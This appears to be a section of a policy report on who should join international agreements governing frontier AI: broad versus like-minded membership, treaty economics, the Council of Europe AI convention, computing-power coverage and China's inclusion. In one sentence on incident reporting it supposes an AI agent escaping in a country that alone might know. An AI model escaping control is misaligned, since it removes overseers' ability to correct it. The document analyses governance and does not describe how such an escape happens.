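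Speed is harder to deal with. The committee in Geneva began serious work on the NPT three years before the first countries signed it. That is a very long time at the rate of progress the UN panel reported for AI agents. Cihon and colleagues note that informal groups of like-minded states may respond faster, but the informal missile club's main limits on range and payload have hardly changed since 1987.

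The Financial Stability Board keeps up better by publishing a list each year of the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy. Those banks then face stricter rules, so governments don't have to negotiate a new agreement whenever a bank grows. Governments could similarly agree once on what developers of dangerous AI models must do, and let a technical body decide every few months which models qualify.

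## Should membership be inclusive or like-minded?

Governments that set up a technical body to decide which models are dangerous would have to choose which other states to let in. An inclusive forum is open to every state, or at least to rivals and to countries that don't build frontier AI. The alternative is a group of like-minded states, usually allies or democracies, that already share enough interests or values to agree on a policy. Economists and political scientists have studied this choice for decades, mostly for pollution and trade. Their answers depend a good deal on what the members are supposed to do together.

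### Do wider agreements have to be weaker?

In 1998, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a well-known argument for starting small. They expected large groups that begin with a few committed members to cooperate more deeply, meaning that members change their behaviour more, than groups that begin with many. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with eleven countries lined up from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. The members vote on one limit for everybody, so the country in the middle of the group gets its way. That is the sixth country if all eleven join but the third if only the five keenest do, so the smaller group adopts a much stricter limit.

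Gilligan accepts this logic for groups that must share a single policy, but many treaties don't require one. The Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, didn't require all members to pollute at the same level. When limits can differ, a reluctant country can promise a small cut without anyone else having to relax their own limits.

Gilligan works through an example with five countries, in which one proposes a limit for each member and the others accept or refuse. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five cuts the total to about 2.2, even though the fifth country still emits 1.34. If the four keener countries exclude the fifth, the total is about 3.5. The excluded country goes back to emitting 2, and the four emit about 1.5 between them instead of 0.8, because they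 had accepted deeper cuts in return for something from the fifth.

This result depends on the model's generous assumption that a treaty fails if any invited country refuses, so no country can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. The fifth country would prefer to do that, and real treaties usually take effect even if some invited countries don't join.

The United States could promise to report on its largest AI training runs while Barbados promised only to report attacks on its banks, and neither promise would weaken the other. Definitions and test methods, however, are most useful when everyone uses the same ones. Gilligan expects the trade-off to return where members need one common policy, as with Europe's single currency. So in theory, a wide group should find it harder to agree on how to measure a dangerous capability than on what each member will do about it.

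Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that the supposed choice between depth and broad participation is too simple, because an agreement can be deep in some respects and shallow in others. For example, governments could set an exact deadline for reporting AI incidents but no penalty for missing it.

### What did the Council of Europe give up?

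Negotiators faced this trade-off when they wrote the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Non-members such as the United States, Canada and Japan took part, and the main dispute was over whether to cover private companies. An early draft had covered both companies and public bodies. The United States wanted the duties to apply to public bodies and each government to decide whether to include companies, while the EU wanted companies covered.

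Under the final text, the rules apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private actors, a government must "address risks and impacts" by applying the treaty's rules or taking other appropriate measures, and it must declare which. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces this wording and records that Ukraine has chosen other measures.

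Gilligan might call this a sensible use of different commitments. The EU's AI Act already regulates companies, so the option takes little protection away from people in Europe. But the clause is weakest in the country with most of the leading frontier AI developers, which could meet its obligation with measures of its own choosing.

The concession may have achieved little. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the ten first signatories in September 2024, according to Eunews (2024). Canada and Japan joined them the following February, and Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The EU counts as one signatory, although it has 27 members.

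The EU ratified the convention in May 2026, 20 months after signing it. According to the Council of Europe, the convention enters into force more than three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five are from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe. In late June the Dutch Treaty Database still showed no date of entry into force for the EU. The convention could be in force by early December only if a fifth signatory had ratified it by the end of August.

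The United States signed under President Biden, but President Trump has since rejected global rules on AI, so American ratification looks unlikely. The negotiators may have weakened the clause on companies to accommodate a country that will never be bound by it. Nobody can know how many other countries would have refused a stricter text, so the case is better evidence that talks among many countries weaken an agreement than that weakening it attracts members.

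### How small should the group be?

In *Minilateralism* (2009), the writer Moisés Naím argued that governments should stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree and instead bring together the smallest number needed to have the largest effect on a problem. He called this the "magic number" and put it at about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gases. For nuclear proliferation it was 21, enough to include every nuclear power.

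Six years later almost every country adopted the Paris Agreement on climate, so large forums could still produce a deal. Each government sets its own target under the agreement, which is roughly what one would expect from Gilligan's argument, but the targets still fall short of the common goal.

A minilateral group need not be like-minded, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. Naím's nuclear group would have included both India and Pakistan, because he chose members for their ability to solve the problem, whether or not they got along. By that test, a minilateral group on frontier AI needs China, so a group of democracies is a different proposal.

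A small group also has to stop its members from leaving. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) shows why this is difficult. Each country would like to free-ride, enjoying the cooler climate while others pay to cut emissions. As a coalition grows, its members agree on costlier cuts, and each gains more by dropping out. In Nordhaus's simplest model, ten identical countries end up in five pairs, and the average price they put on carbon is a fifth of the ideal.

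Nordhaus's remedy is a club, a voluntary group whose members pay dues because membership is worth more to them than the dues. Members must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders with little loss to themselves, and no member should want to leave. In the climate version, members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff of perhaps 2% on everything they import from non-members. He estimates that the tariff would cost the United States about $10 billion a year if it alone stayed out. The members who levied it would gain, whereas most sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them.

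An AI club could use access to chips, models or customers in the same way, but each is an awkward substitute for the tariff. Refusing to sell chips costs the club's own companies money. A penalty also gives an outsider a reason to join only if joining would end it. The United States already restricts the chips that China can buy, so a club could reward China for joining only by relaxing those controls, which American officials who want to keep China behind would be reluctant to do.

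Nordhaus is also warier than Gilligan of giving each member a different commitment. He prefers a single carbon price because separate targets make countries fight over shares. Suppose three countries gain 300 from cooperating and a majority can decide how to divide it. They might start with 100 each, but two of them could then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them more than 110, and no division lasts. Governments that bargained over national shares of AI computing could get stuck in the same way. Different duties are probably safer when they depend on what a country does, such as building or buying models, than when negotiators bargain over each number.

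### When does one absent country matter?

In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett explains why some shared benefits are much easier to provide than others. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because the disease can spread again from a single country that fails to stop it. Slowing climate change depends on total effort, so countries can make progress even if a few small ones do nothing. Other problems need only one capable state to act. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly's review of Barrett's later book (*Book Review*, 2009) gives the example of a system to deflect an asteroid, which would protect everyone no matter who built it.

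Incident reporting is close to a weakest-link problem, because the country where an AI agent escapes may be the only one that knows. In Barrett's account of SARS, Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. International rules at the time required reports only of plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. An AI rule that listed known types of incident would have the same gap, so a duty to report any serious harm would be safer.

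For weakest-link problems, binding many states to a modest duty is more valuable than binding a few to a demanding one. Barrett suggests that a treaty may be a poor tool for such problems, because every state is needed and each can decline to sign. The World Health Organization's regulations bind all its members except those that expressly reject them. A similar rule for AI incidents would bind governments that have no objection but would never get round to ratifying a treaty.

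Common evaluations depend more on the best single effort, because one good institute can develop a test that everyone uses. Wider use also makes the results easier to compare. Barrett notes that once enough countries have adopted a technology, the rest may find it in their own interest to follow. A small group could therefore write the tests, provided it published them and let others propose changes. Otherwise, countries outside the group might end up with tests that ignore their languages.

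Sharing secrets about dangerous capabilities requires the smallest group. If a tester finds out how a model can help someone make a pathogen, that information is only as safe as it is with the least secure member. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 2% chance of a leak each year. A group of ten would then have about an 18% chance of at least one leak in a year, and a group of 193 would have about a 98% chance. Other states can receive a warning and advice on protecting themselves without being told the method.

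For limits on development, the right membership depends on how a disaster would happen. If the danger grows with the number of risky models, a club that restrains most developers does some good even when others carry on. But if a single uncontrolled model could cause a catastrophe, every state able to build one has to take part. This is a weakest-link problem, but it involves only a few countries, so a forum of all 193 UN members would still be larger than necessary.

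Threats are also more believable when few countries are involved. Barrett imagines the United States and Canada agreeing to clean up the Great Lakes, where each can deter cheating by threatening to resume its own pollution. The United States and China could likewise threaten to resume AI training. But carrying out that threat would bring back the danger both wanted to avoid, and the cheater might already be too far ahead for the other to catch up. An AI limit would therefore need early detection of cheating more than severe punishment afterwards.

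Help for states without expertise poses a different problem, because the countries that need it can't pay for it. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of the world's health research money went to the diseases behind 90% of the burden on the poorest people. Rich countries paid for a polio vaccine because polio threatened them too, but they had less reason to pay for vaccines against tropical diseases. AI companies will similarly protect their largest markets first, and a safeguard that works in a language with few speakers may never find a buyer. The group providing this help should therefore include both countries that can pay and countries that can explain what they need. A group of rich democracies would have the money but would often have to guess what other countries need.

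### How much of the world's computing would each group cover?

Tanner and colleagues report UN panel figures that put the American share of the largest AI supercomputers at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for everyone else.

| Group | Share of computing power covered |
| --- | --- |
| US-led club without China | 75%, or up to 85% if all other countries join |
| Deal between the United States and China | 90% |
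| Coalition with neither | At most 10% |
| Universal forum | Up to 100%, if everyone accepts the rules |

Strict rules for part of the world can achieve more than weak rules for all of it. If China joined the largest possible US-led club, coverage would rise from 85% to 100%. If everyone had to accept weaker rules for China to join, the wider agreement would still achieve more as long as the rules kept more than 85% of their strictness, which leaves little room for compromise. But if only China took on weaker duties, as Gilligan's argument allows, any commitment it kept would be a gain. A coalition without the US or China would need rules more than eight times as strict to match the largest US-led club, which isn't realistic.

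Nobody can measure strictness that precisely. The arithmetic also adds up danger machine by machine, but if one model could cause a catastrophe, a club with 85% of the computing power would still be exposed to models from the other 15%.

Computing power is an imperfect measure in other ways. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, people can run copies on much smaller machines in countries that never joined the agreement. Efficiency gains also weaken the measure. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in a little over three years. An agreement based on a fixed amount of computing would then miss models as dangerous as those it was meant to cover.

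National shares also don't show who uses the computers. Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad, and American companies own data centres in many countries. The coalition without the United States or China is stronger than the table suggests, because it could include the Netherlands, home to the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, which would give it some bargaining power.

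### Should China be inside?

The case for keeping China out is partly about security. Anything its officials learned about how a model breaks into networks could help Chinese hackers, and Western governments have no reliable way to check what happens in a Chinese laboratory. Supporters of a democratic club also expect China to resist independent inspectors and whistleblower protections. They would rather agree on strict rules among democracies first and negotiate with China later from a stronger position. Dario Amodei's proposal at Evian also left China out.

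People who want China included reply that it already builds frontier models, so leaving it out doesn't make those models safer. Its absence also gives American companies a reason to reject limits at home, because they can say a Chinese rival would overtake them. And China can act independently, as it did with armed drones and is doing with its AI organisation in Shanghai.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. People who worry about espionage are usually right that secrets should stay among like-minded states, but incident reports usually call for wider membership, as people who worry about accidents argue. Governments can choose different members for different tasks. At Bletchley Park, for example, China signed the declaration on risks but stayed outside the testing plan.

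Membership is hardest to decide for agreements that limit AI development, and answering two questions would settle much of the disagreement. The first is whether outsiders can verify that China is keeping its promises, and whether China can verify that the United States is keeping its own. If they can, including China is clearly better. If they can't, China's signature adds little, but democracies that agreed to limits without China would also be restricting themselves without knowing what China was doing.

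The value of a like-minded club also depends on how far behind China is. A club whose developers were a year ahead could hold back a dangerous model for up to about a year before a Chinese developer matched it. The club might use that time to improve safeguards, so a limit agreed only among like-minded countries could still be useful. But the limit can't last much longer than the lead, and pausing shortens the lead.

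### What do states outside the clubs have a right to expect?

Naím expected countries left out of small groups to call them undemocratic, but thought ending the deadlock was worth that criticism. The fairness of the complaint depends on the rule. If the G7 governments agreed to inspect their own laboratories, people elsewhere would be safer without having to give anything up. The complaint would be stronger if the same governments decided who could buy chips or use the best models, because they would then be making choices for people in other countries.

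Admitting more states doesn't fully answer the complaint about exclusion. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that although there are a great many forums on AI, only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most important ones. Twenty years ago, the International Task Force on Global Public Goods similarly found that in other fields, most developing countries lacked the capacity to take part in negotiations or carry out the results, so they were "more takers than makers of the global agenda".

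Even in a forum open to every country, a few well-staffed delegations can end up writing the text. A smaller group might listen to poor countries more if it paid for their advisers and asked for their comments early. But it could stop doing so at any time, which is why those countries still value a vote at the UN.

Outsiders also have a practical claim, because a group that wants reports from every country has to send warnings to every country. A hospital in Nairobi may notice a failure that testers in London missed, and its government will be more willing to share this if it expects something back.

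### Can a small group open up later?

Naím wanted small groups to write the rules and then admit any country willing to follow them. Nordhaus leaves open whether a climate club should begin that way or with a grand conference. Some research on trade supports building agreements in stages. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups struggle to agree on deep commitments in a first agreement because their members' preferences differ so much, and they expect the problem to disappear in follow-up deals.

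The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent. It took effect in 1989 with 29 countries and the European Community, which together consumed 82% of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, according to Gilligan. Once enough countries had signed, members restricted trade with those that refused to comply. As more countries joined, staying out became more expensive. Anomaly credits these sanctions with discouraging free-riders and reassuring members that others would do their part, but notes that companies had fairly cheap substitutes for the chemicals. Frontier models have no cheap and safe substitute. An AI agreement could grow this way more easily if it began with inexpensive duties, such as incident reports, and left limits on training for later.

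Outsiders may accept rules they didn't write if membership brings something they want, such as early warnings or secure access to models. Joining is easier when the founders publish the entry conditions in advance and no single member can block an applicant over an unrelated dispute, as Italy blocked India from the Missile Technology Control Regime. Poorer countries may also need more time and some money.

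Above all, newcomers need a say in what happens next. Most of the Friends Group had no say in the Hiroshima process's code. That is tolerable while the code is voluntary and places no burden on them, but it would be much harder to accept if the code determined which models they could buy.

Founders rarely like giving up control, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty the nuclear powers have kept their privileges for more than half a century. Barrett notes that in UN peacekeeping, the permanent members of the Security Council make the decisions and carry most of the cost. The more other countries share that cost, the harder they press to change the rules or the Council's membership. An AI club that asked newcomers to pay dues or open their laboratories would face the same pressure. Its founders could prepare by setting a date in the first agreement for all members to renegotiate the rules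 with equal votes. They would find that easier to promise before they knew which countries would be ahead by then.
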